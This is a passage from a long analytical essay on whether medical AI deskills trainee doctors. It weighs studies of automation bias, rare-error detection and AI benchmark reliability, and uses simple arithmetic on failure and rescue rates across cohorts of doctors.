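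The residents made fewer errors and agreed with each other more as the AI became more available. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with the AI's scores always on screen. But eight people who can all see the same suggested answer will tend to agree, whether or not they have learned anything. Savardi and colleagues also report that the residents resisted the AI's mistakes when these were more than 2 points out on the 18-point total. That is encouraging for the rescue rate, but the study didn't test the residents later without AI, so it can't show whether they became better or worse at reading X-rays.

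### What medical students say about themselves

Two surveys followed medical students over time, and their results seem to disagree. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students at three Chinese universities three times during 12 months of supervised hospital work. Of the 450 students who started, 372 finished. The students used software that looks for nodules on lung scans and a system that suggests diagnoses from the patient's record. Those who reported more involvement with AI at the start rated their own critical thinking higher a year later, even after adjusting for their earlier ratings. Each standard deviation of AI involvement was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation in critical thinking.

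The students reported all of these measures themselves. Their average critical thinking score rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale, but every student had AI, and a year on the wards might have produced the same rise without it. The questionnaires also overlapped. The AI involvement questionnaire asked how far students critically evaluate the AI's recommendations, and the critical thinking questionnaire included "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions". Students who think of themselves as careful would score high on both. The paper also attributes 38 percent of the association to greater AI literacy (understanding how AI works and where it fails), but its own estimates, 0.142 out of a total of 0.237, give 60 percent. Yang and colleagues say the design can't establish cause and effect, and that nobody should assume the same benefits without supervision.

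Wei and Wang's survey of 648 medical students in Zhejiang province points the other way. The students completed three questionnaires about four weeks apart, and those who were more dependent on AI scored lower on clinical reasoning two months later, with a standardised coefficient of −0.32. The association between dependence and weak critical thinking was smaller among students with more AI literacy. But the reasoning score came from an inventory in which students describe their own style of diagnostic thinking, and Wei and Wang caution that it doesn't measure accuracy. They also had no reasoning scores from the start of the study, so students who were already weak may have relied on AI more. It is also suspicious that all 648 students in the final sample answered every item on all three questionnaires.

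The two findings are compatible because the surveys asked about different behaviour. On Yang and colleagues' scale, students scored higher if they checked the AI and combined its suggestions with their own reasoning. Wei and Wang measured how far students let AI think for them and how uncomfortable they felt without it. They point out that a student can use AI often without depending on it, for instance by forming a diagnosis before using AI to look for supporting evidence. It is unsurprising that careful thinking goes with more careful use of AI and less dependence on it. Neither survey shows whether the students' thinking habits or their ways of using AI came first.

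### Experiments with pupils and programmers

Outside medicine, researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI and then tested them all without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Over four mathematics sessions, the pupils practised with only their notes and textbooks, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. They then took an exam unaided.

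Compared with the pupils who had only their notes, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice, and those with the tutor 127 percent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as those pupils. This is false proficiency in miniature, and the pupils themselves didn't notice. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. (The chatbot also got about half the problems wrong, so bad answers may have contributed.)

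In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying if future doctors are expected to catch AI's mistakes. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

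The previous section mentioned *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) as evidence about effort. In it, Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it. After that, they were less accurate and less persistent than people who had never had one. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for answers outright rather than hints.

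Unlike the medical studies, these experiments used random assignment followed by a test without AI. They show that AI can improve a learner's work while leaving the learner less able to do it alone. They also suggest that asking AI for answers harms learning more than asking it for help. The Turkish pupils also misjudged their own learning, which is one more reason to distrust surveys in which medical students rate themselves.

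The size of these effects doesn't carry over to medical training. A pupil who skipped the thinking in a 90-minute session took the exam soon afterwards, with no chance to catch up. Medical trainees meet the same problems hundreds of times over several years. They work with seniors who can ask them to explain a decision, and they have to pass exams. A small loss on each case could disappear with repetition. It could also accumulate, because a trainee who has the AI for every case never has to manage one without it, whereas the researchers took the AI away from the pupils. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which happens.

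The type of AI matters too. All three experiments used chatbots that could supply the whole answer. That is a reasonable model for a student who asks OpenEvidence for a list of diagnoses, but a poor one for a trainee using detection software, who still has to steer the camera, expose the folds and decide what to do about each box the software draws. That remaining work may partly explain why the doctors in Kraków did so well.

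### Could AI make later generations better?

If the harm comes from getting answers too early, better teaching software could avoid much of it. A few small medical studies suggest that AI can teach. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, working with AI or sitting with an expert. Afterwards the self-study group averaged 38 points, the AI group 52 and the expert's group 54. With only 12 residents, the difference between the AI and expert groups means little, but both scored well above the self-study group. Few hospitals can give every trainee as much time with an expert as they want, but software could be available to all of them.

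Other results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of students learning to read X-rays. Cheng and colleagues found that students who trained with AI became better at identifying hip fractures, especially those who started out weakest. Dao and colleagues found no significant benefit for chest X-rays. Their students practised on 15 images, compared with 100 in the hip fracture study. The chest software was also less accurate, since it had to detect many kinds of abnormality, not just fractures. If these differences explain the results, training with AI should work better as the software becomes more accurate and trainees see more cases.

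Even accurate AI explanations may not help students learn to diagnose. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) cite a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which verified, correct AI explanations did not improve students' diagnoses. They suggest that learners acquire shallower knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. Turner, a researcher quoted by JMIR, reports "sparks of potential upskilling" when AI demands effort from the learner and deskilling when it replaces that effort. The Turkish experiment supports the claim about deskilling but not the one about upskilling. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, and its pupils scored more than twice as high in practice as those who worked from their notes, but they did no better in the exam. The exam result matters more by the standard Sullivan (2026) proposes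 in *The real test of an AI tutor*, which is to judge such systems by what learners can do without them.

A good AI tutor could still produce a generation of doctors better than the last. It could show trainees hundreds of examples of a disease that a single hospital sees twice a year, make them commit to an answer each time and correct them immediately. The evidence doesn't rule this out. But medical schools would have to choose software designed for teaching, and trainees would have to use it even with a quicker tool for getting the work done on the same phone.

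The physician Rachael Bedard suggested in a September 2026 essay that today's trainees may turn out to be the worst-affected generation. This is one physician's opinion, but it fits the experiments reasonably well. Today's trainees have easy access to chatbots that give complete answers, and their teachers are still working out how to respond. Those who train in ten years' time may have better tutors and teachers who know what to look for. Skill would then be lowest among today's trainees, while AI still fails fairly often, and would partly recover in later generations.

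### What a proper comparison would need

To test assumption (B) directly, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test them all without it. Comparing today's trainees with their teachers at the same age would not isolate the effect of AI, because cameras, working hours and patients have also changed. Trainees in one hospital share supervisors and software, so researchers might have to randomise whole training programmes instead of individual trainees.

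The study would have to be much larger than the one in Kraków. If doctors' true detection rates vary by about 7 points, as they appear to in the Norwegian figures, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference would require nearly 40 doctors in each group, each doing about 200 colonoscopies without AI. Randomising whole programmes would require more doctors. The researchers would need to report results from the first weeks without AI separately, and repeat the test some years later to see whether any gap closes.

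They would also need a test with the AI on. Recorded videos in which the software has been set to miss a growth would show how often each group notices the growth, which an ordinary detection rate does not measure. Logging how trainees use the software would be better than asking them, and Yang and colleagues recommend this for future work on students.

No such study exists, and researchers may not have long to do one in colonoscopy. Once every training hospital leaves the software on, researchers will have to persuade some to switch it off to get a comparison group.

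## Does a lost skill matter less when AI fails less often?

Even if the next generation of doctors is weaker without AI, their patients could still be safer than today's, provided AI fails rarely enough. That is assumption (D), and simple arithmetic shows how rare the failures would have to be. Decades of experiments suggest that doctors' ability to catch failures is linked to how often the failures happen, but the arithmetic treats the two as separate.

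### A worked example

If doctors use the AI in *N* cases, with a failure rate *f* and a rescue rate *r*, the number of unrescued failures is *N* × *f* × (1 − *r*). The table shows this number for 100,000 cases in each cohort, using invented figures.

| Cohort | Failure rate (*f*) | Rescue rate (*r*) | AI failures | Unrescued failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 5% | 80% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Transition | 3% | 40% | 3,000 | 1,800 |
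| AI-trained | 0.5% | 10% | 500 | 450 |

The AI improves at every step, but the number of unrescued failures rises before it falls. Between the first two rows, failures drop by two fifths, but the share that doctors miss triples from 20 to 60 percent. By the last row, doctors rescue almost nobody, but this hardly matters because the AI fails so seldom. Bedard guessed that today's trainees may be the generation whose skill is worst affected, and with numbers like these, the same would be true of their patients.

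A later generation (2) is safer than an earlier one (1) if *f*₂(1 − *r*₂) is smaller than *f*₁(1 − *r*₁). Rearranged, the condition is

*f*₂ / *f*₁ < (1 − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₂).

In the worst case, the later doctors rescue nobody, so *r*₂ is zero and the right-hand side is 1 − *r*₁. The better the pre-AI cohort is at rescuing failures, the more AI has to improve to make up for the lost skill. If that cohort rescues half of failures, patients are safer only if failures fall more than twofold. If it rescues 80 percent, they have to fall more than fivefold, and if it rescues 95 percent, more than twentyfold.

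Sparrow and Hatherley made a slightly weaker claim than this. They wrote that it will matter less if later doctors lack the older skills. That claim is about the harm the missing skill causes, which is the number of failures that a doctor with the old skills would have rescued and the new doctor does not, or *N* × *f* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂). In the example, this is 1,200 for the transition cohort and 350 for the AI-trained cohort. The loss therefore matters less for the AI-trained cohort, although that cohort has lost more skill. But even if a cohort like this is safer overall than its teachers, a doctor with the old skills would have caught 350 of its 450 unrescued failures.

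The number of cases can also change. If AI makes each examination quicker or cheaper and the AI-trained cohort handles three times as many, its 450 unrescued failures become 1,350, more than the pre-AI cohort had. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that hospitals will spend the time AI saves on longer appointments, and hospitals may see more patients instead. The risk to each patient would be the same as before the increase, however, and some of the extra 200,000 patients might otherwise have had no examination. Whether the higher total is worse overall depends on what would have happened to those patients otherwise.

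Suppose doctors without AI would make 4,000 errors in the same 100,000 cases. Even the transition cohort, with 1,800 errors, makes less than half as many. AI can therefore be a large net gain throughout, even if the middle generation does worse than the one before it. That decline would be a poor argument for keeping AI out of hospitals, but a better one for maintaining doctors' skills during those years. But the 4,000 figure is for doctors who learned the task without AI. The transition cohort would probably make more errors than that if a hospital took the AI away, so the hospital could not return to how things were just by removing it.

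### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every failure equally, so a missed 3-millimetre polyp adds as much to the total as a missed cancer. If AI improves mostly on easy, trivial cases, the total could fall while serious harm rises. The formula also doesn't distinguish between failures that happen one at a time and failures that affect thousands of patients on the same day, which the next section discusses.

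It also treats outages and silent errors alike, although only silent errors have to be suspected first. A doctor who suspects 30 percent of silent errors and handles 90 percent of those correctly will handle only 27 percent of all silent errors correctly.

The mix of outages and silent errors can matter as much as the failure rate. Suppose the AI-trained cohort's hospitals can postpone or refer nine out of ten cases in an outage, while its doctors catch one silent error in ten. If the cohort's 500 failures consist of 400 outages and 100 silent errors, 130 go unrescued (40 outages and 90 silent errors), compared with 370 if there are 100 outages and 400 silent errors. An AI system that became more reliable only by having fewer outages would still make as many silent errors, which are the hardest failures to catch.

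A more awkward omission is that doctors sometimes reject correct AI advice. Sparrow and Hatherley describe a patient who received a 37-fold overdose of antibiotics because staff ignored several computerised warnings. Hospital staff see so many irrelevant alerts that they learn to disregard every alert.

Overruling the AI when it is correct becomes a relatively more important mistake as AI improves. Suppose that doctors in the pre-AI cohort, who catch 80 percent of the AI's wrong outputs, also overrule 1 percent of its correct ones. In 100,000 cases with a failure rate of 5 percent, they catch 4,000 wrong outputs and reject 950 correct ones, so a doctor who disagrees with the AI is right about four times in five. If the failure rate drops to 0.5 percent and the doctors' skill stays the same, they catch 400 wrong outputs and reject 995 correct ones. A doctor who disagrees is then right less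 than three times in ten, and if every such decision stood, the doctors would introduce more errors than they corrected.

A sensible doctor in that position overrules the AI less often, or treats a disagreement as a reason to repeat the test or ask a colleague. If doctors overrule it less often without making these extra checks, the rescue rate falls even though nobody has lost any skill. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions, which she called "an impossible task". That is a little too strong for medicine, because a doctor can often see things that the AI can't, for example by examining the patient. Still, some of the fall in *r* between cohorts would come from doctors' good judgement.

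The rescue rate also depends on how hard people look for errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) presents an economic model of people who label data with an AI assistant. As in the formula above, the final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person fails to detect it. The chance of detection rises with the person's effort, and people who have not seen the AI fail for months have little reason to make that effort.

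### Why people miss rare failures

Wartime and post-war research into vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded from this that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that alarms have to do it instead. This leaves open who notices when an alarm has failed. Some plants made operators write down readings regularly to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

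Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this kind of monitoring in a simple flight simulator. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. Their job was also to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the switching one.

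This experiment mainly compared steady with varying reliability, and the steady group included people whose system was consistently poor. Their attention seems to have dropped because the system never changed, though writers on automation often cite the experiment as proof that reliable machines make people complacent. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. They were still able to spot faults, but when they were busy their attention went elsewhere. A doctor doing a colonoscopy is similarly busy, having to steer the camera, wash the bowel and watch the patient.

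In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures in a laboratory missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. Some of those misses were hasty responses that people could correct if they got a second chance, so it was unclear how much the finding applied to professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested expert readers of mammograms (breast X-rays). The experts missed 30 percent of a set of cancers placed among their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

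The experts had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article about this research, suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. According to the article, people also have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding doctors that a rare finding is important is unlikely to help much.

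These experiments were about rare diseases, but an AI's silent omissions pose much the same problem, because good software leaves few targets for the doctor to find unaided. Suppose that a doctor working alone has an adenoma to find in 30 of every 100 colonoscopies. If detection software marks 90 percent of these patients' adenomas, the doctor has an unmarked one to find in only 3 examinations out of 100, and if it marks 99 percent, in 3 out of 1,000.

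People can be much more likely to miss something when it is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

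With those figures, the formula gives 8 misses in 10,000 searches for an item that appears in 1 percent of searches and escapes notice 8 percent of the time. It gives about 11 misses for an item that appears in 0.15 percent of searches and escapes notice 73 percent of the time. Players therefore miss the second item slightly more often in total, even though it is nearly seven times rarer. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because 1 percent was the lower limit for the common group and many of those items must have appeared more often. Players of a game also have less training and less at stake than doctors. Still, it shows that (D) can fail through rarity alone, without anyone losing a skill.

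The mammography result gives a more favourable answer. The share of cancers missed rose from 12 percent when they were common to 30 percent when they were rare, a factor of 2.5. Any set of examinations in which cancer could be called common would contain it at much more than 2.5 times the rate in ordinary screening, which is about 0.5 to 1 percent according to Mitroff. Total misses therefore fall as cancers become rarer, but more slowly than the number of cancers does.

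Having a second person check helps less when both people have the same bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the judgements of several people who were labelling images. The groups usually missed fewer targets than individuals did. But in one condition, only 10 percent of images contained a target, and individuals missed more than half of the targets. Adding more judgements did not help there, because a majority vote misses any target that most people miss.

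### More automation and too much trust

How much of the task the machine does also affects how well people cope with its failures. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk given at NASA, Wickens (2021) argues that automation helps while it works, but that the more it does, the more harm its failure causes. The main support for this claim is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which found that higher degrees of automation improved people's routine performance but made them worse at coping when it failed, especially once the machine chose what to do instead of only presenting information.

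Their finding is about the degree of automation, which is different from reliability. Detection software for colonoscopy is fairly low on this scale, and a chatbot that gives a finished diagnosis with a treatment plan is much higher. Medical AI is moving up the scale as it becomes more reliable, so *f* and *r* may both be falling for partly separate reasons.

Doctors may also trust AI more than it deserves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who must choose between taking more care over each project and finishing more projects. When the AI improves and the worker judges it accurately, the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, and total performance rises. A worker who overrates the AI reduces effort on each project too much, and over a certain range a better AI makes total performance worse.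 A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

This is a mathematical model with no data from doctors, so it shows only that the paradox is possible. But it gives a reason why the transition may be the dangerous period. Doctors who read every week about AI solving harder problems could easily trust the system in their own clinic more than its record justifies. In the model, the same decision lowers the effort per case and raises the number of cases, so the transition cohort could then face both a lower *r* and a higher *N*.

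Complacency can cancel out only so much progress, because doctors can't miss more than 100 percent of failures. If the pre-AI cohort misses 20 percent, then rarity, distraction, overtrust and lost skill can together multiply that share by at most five. Once failures are more than five times rarer, patients are safer even if doctors miss every one, as long as the number of cases stays the same. The experiments on rare events make it more likely that safety gets worse in the meantime, but they don't overturn Sparrow and Hatherley's long-run claim.

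In one respect, the experiments support the idea that a lost skill matters less when AI fails less often. If a highly skilled doctor would also miss most rare silent errors, then losing the skill harms fewer patients than the earlier estimate of 350 extra failures in the AI-trained cohort suggests. That estimate was based on a doctor with the old skills still catching 80 percent of failures when only one case in 200 has one. At a more realistic 40 percent, the missing skill accounts for 150 extra failures. But this also means that skilled doctors are a weaker safeguard for a very reliable AI than they appear to be.

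### Does experience protect doctors from wrong advice?

Several experiments have measured what doctors do when AI gives them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

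| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column approximates how often readers caught silent errors. Very experienced radiologists did so more than twice as often as beginners, but even they followed the wrong suggestion, or made some other mistake, more than half the time. Moderately experienced readers did hardly better than beginners. When the supposed AI suggested a rating that was too high, inexperienced readers also moved their ratings further towards it.

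The figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would accept in a working system. Judging by the research on rare events, a radiologist who met one wrong suggestion in several hundred would be less alert than those in the experiment. But a radiologist at work can also look at earlier scans and discuss a doubtful case with someone.

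*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, separates the two kinds of failure unusually well. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers' score fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers scored 19 both times.

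Without AI, the beginners and the experts scored the same on these scans, so they would have done equally well in an outage. The experts did much better only when the AI was confidently wrong. With so few readers in each group, the identical scores are partly luck. But the result is a warning against testing young doctors only with the AI switched off, because a doctor could pass that test and still be easily misled by the AI.

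Other experiments have found an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* asked general practitioners and medical students to diagnose middle-ear disease from photographs of eardrums. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The least experienced physicians gained the most from having AI support.

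The largest of these studies, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested nearly 800 people on images of skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that primary care physicians maintained their accuracy when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. Medical students followed wrong advice noticeably more often than experienced doctors. For people with no medical training, a language model's explanations raised accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong.

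The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view. The order may partly explain why they resisted the AI more than the radiologists in Cologne and elsewhere who readily followed the supposed AI, although the tasks also differed. Order also matters across generations of doctors, because with detection software in colonoscopy, the doctor rarely gets to decide first.

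In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the same study, Zewe adds that the people who deferred most to AI were those who did worst without it. This is the most direct evidence that the rescue rate for silent errors rises with unaided skill. The correlation doesn't prove that a doctor who loses skill will start to defer more, but it is what one would expect if people need their own opinion to notice that the AI's is wrong. Zewe also reports that AI did better than people when a disease looked subtle, but people did much better than AI when there were atypical symptoms or irrelevant features in the image. If that pattern lasts, many of the AI's remaining errors will be ones that a skilled doctor is well placed to catch.

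### Can training in AI use take the place of experience?

If beginners are easy to mislead, medical schools might teach them about AI's weaknesses. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. ("AI-trained" here means trained to use AI, not taught medicine with it.) Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

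Doctors who got unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnosis by an adjusted 18 points. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

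Twenty hours of teaching did not fully protect these doctors from the AI's flawed advice, even though consulting it was optional. The teaching may still have helped, but the trial had no group of doctors without it for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), mentioned in the previous section, did include such a group. The researchers gave 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements 25 multiple-choice questions, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports that students scored 21 percent with no explanation, 23 percent with a correct one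 and 9 percent with a misleading one.

A score of 21 percent is very low, about what the students would have got by guessing if each question had five options. The questions were evidently too hard for them, so the trial is weak evidence about students working on problems at their own level. It is also hard to say why correct explanations made almost no difference to people who knew so little. But the fall to 9 percent shows that misleading advice can push people below the score they would get with no help. In that group, 70 percent of the wrong answers were the one the AI had argued for, compared with 25 percent in the group without explanations.

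These students would score 21 percent in an outage, and they scored 9 percent with silent errors. On a three-point scale, their confidence averaged 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students with misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they had little reason to stop and ask a supervisor.

### Where a middle generation is most at risk

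Experience protects doctors from silent errors, but the protection ranges from complete in the eardrum study to a rescue rate of less than half in mammography. None of these experiments compared doctors who had learned with AI to doctors who had learned without it. Their inexperienced readers were simply junior, and junior doctors improve with time. Using them as stand-ins for the transition cohort probably makes that cohort look worse than it will be after twenty years in practice.

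Even so, the worked example comes out differently when the mammography figures replace the invented ones. Very experienced radiologists missed 54.5 percent of the wrong suggestions, and inexperienced ones missed 80.2 percent. By the condition above, *f*₂/*f*₁ has to be below 54.5/80.2, or 0.68, for unrescued failures to fall. Cutting silent errors by about a third would therefore make up for replacing the most experienced readers with the least experienced. In the worked example, failures fell from 5 to 3 percent between the first two cohorts. With these rescue rates, unrescued failures would fall from 2,725 to about 2,400, so the middle generation would no longer do worse than the first.

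It disappears because the experts were not very good at catching wrong suggestions to begin with. The doctors in the invented example started out rescuing 80 percent of failures, so they had a lot of skill to lose. If the skin disease study better reflects experienced doctors, they too start with a high rescue rate, and the risk from losing the skill is high again.

Outages are different because noticing them takes no skill. A doctor who learned the task without AI can usually still do it, if a little less well than before, so the first generation's rescue rate for outages should be high. If it is 90 percent, and a later generation that never properly learned the task manages 50 percent, outages have to become more than five times rarer before patients are safer. Routine screening can often wait until the system is back, but a patient with chest pain needs someone to read the heart tracing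 now. A middle generation of patients is therefore most likely to fare worst when doctors have stopped learning an urgent task and the system they rely on for it still goes down fairly often. The three doctors in Kraków who had trained with detection software coped well without it, but they had done hundreds of supervised procedures by hand. A trainee who has relied on AI to interpret every heart tracing has no equivalent practice.

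## Will medical AI keep getting more reliable, and will its failures stay isolated?

The arithmetic so far relies on assumption (C), that AI fails less often with each new cohort of doctors. Higher test scores alone don't establish this. The errors that injure patients must also become rarer, failures must not hit every hospital on the same day, and AI must keep improving even if doctors get worse at judging its work.

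### Higher scores on the same tests

Progress is easiest to see when researchers give successive models the same test. A Harvard-led team made such a comparison in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. They tested o1-preview, a language model OpenAI released in September 2024, on cases that earlier studies had given to the older GPT-4 and to doctors.

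On 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89 percent. GPT-4 scored 42 percent, and doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 41 percent.

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the gain was less clear for "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor has to consider early and where mistakes are most dangerous. In a typical case o1-preview listed 92 percent of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. With only 18 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement. The newer model did better than GPT-4 on 17 of the 70 journal cases but worse on five. Doctors who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn again after an update.

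The researchers then tried o1, the full version of the model, on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses using only written information. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

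| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency room | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI did best relative to the doctors when patients had just arrived and there was least information, but it still missed the diagnosis in a third of them. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because it didn't test decisions about who needs treatment at once and where each patient should go, which take up much of emergency doctors' effort.

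In the more recent *AusClinBench* (2026), Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, asked 28 models the same 142 questions about local clinical rules between July and October 2026. The questions cover, for example, who qualifies for a subsidised medicine, when a vaccine is due and which warning signs need urgent care. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 92.7 percent correctly, and the worst 51.5 percent.

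Epstein also separated confident errors from cases where the model declined to answer. This is close to the difference between a silent error and an outage. Several models appeared in both an older and a newer version, including these six:

| Older and newer version | Correct | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 (Anthropic) | 72.8%, then 83.2% | 25.0%, then 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Anthropic) | 82.2%, then 83.9% | 17.0%, then 16.1% |
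| Kimi K2.6 and K3 (Moonshot) | 61.8%, then 78.1% | 23.5%, then 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, July and September tests | 63.2%, then 69.3% | 30.1%, then 29.9% |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (xAI) | 77.2%, then 76.6% | 19.1%, then 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 64.7%, then 57.4% | 32.4%, then 36.8% |

With so few questions, each score is uncertain by seven or eight points either way, so the fall in Qwen's score could be chance. The older version of Kimi failed on 38.2 percent of questions and the newer one on 21.9 percent. Those failures include questions the model declined to answer, which fell from 14.7 percent to 1.5 percent. Most of the improvement was therefore in failures a doctor could have seen, and confident errors fell by only about an eighth.

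Many of these errors look fixable. In 86 percent of the failures that Epstein classified, the model answered correctly once it had the text of the rule. A product that looks up the current rule before answering could therefore be much more reliable than the model alone, if it finds the right one.

### Serious errors and unfamiliar patients

Models with similar average scores can differ widely in how much harm they might do. On a set of women's health questions, *WHBench* (2026) reports average scores of 72.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but harm rates of 12.8 and 47.5 percent. Harm rates still fell across OpenAI's models, from 83.7 percent for GPT-4o to 61.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and 47.5 percent for GPT-5.4.

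In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm directly. They adapted 100 cases in which Stanford doctors had asked a specialist for advice, and had physicians rate more than 4,000 possible recommendations. In results updated in 2026, following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing.

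More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions. An AI system might recommend three sensible tests and leave out a fourth that the patient urgently needs. Nothing in such an answer is false, so a doctor can spot the omission only by knowing what else belongs there. The grading often counted advice as missing when the AI had implied it but not spelled it out, so the true rates may be lower, though omissions would probably still account for most severe errors.

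Wu and colleagues also changed details that should not have affected the advice, for example by adding an irrelevant condition to the patient's history. All the models did worse on the altered cases. This matters for assumption (C) because real patients differ from test cases in many irrelevant ways.

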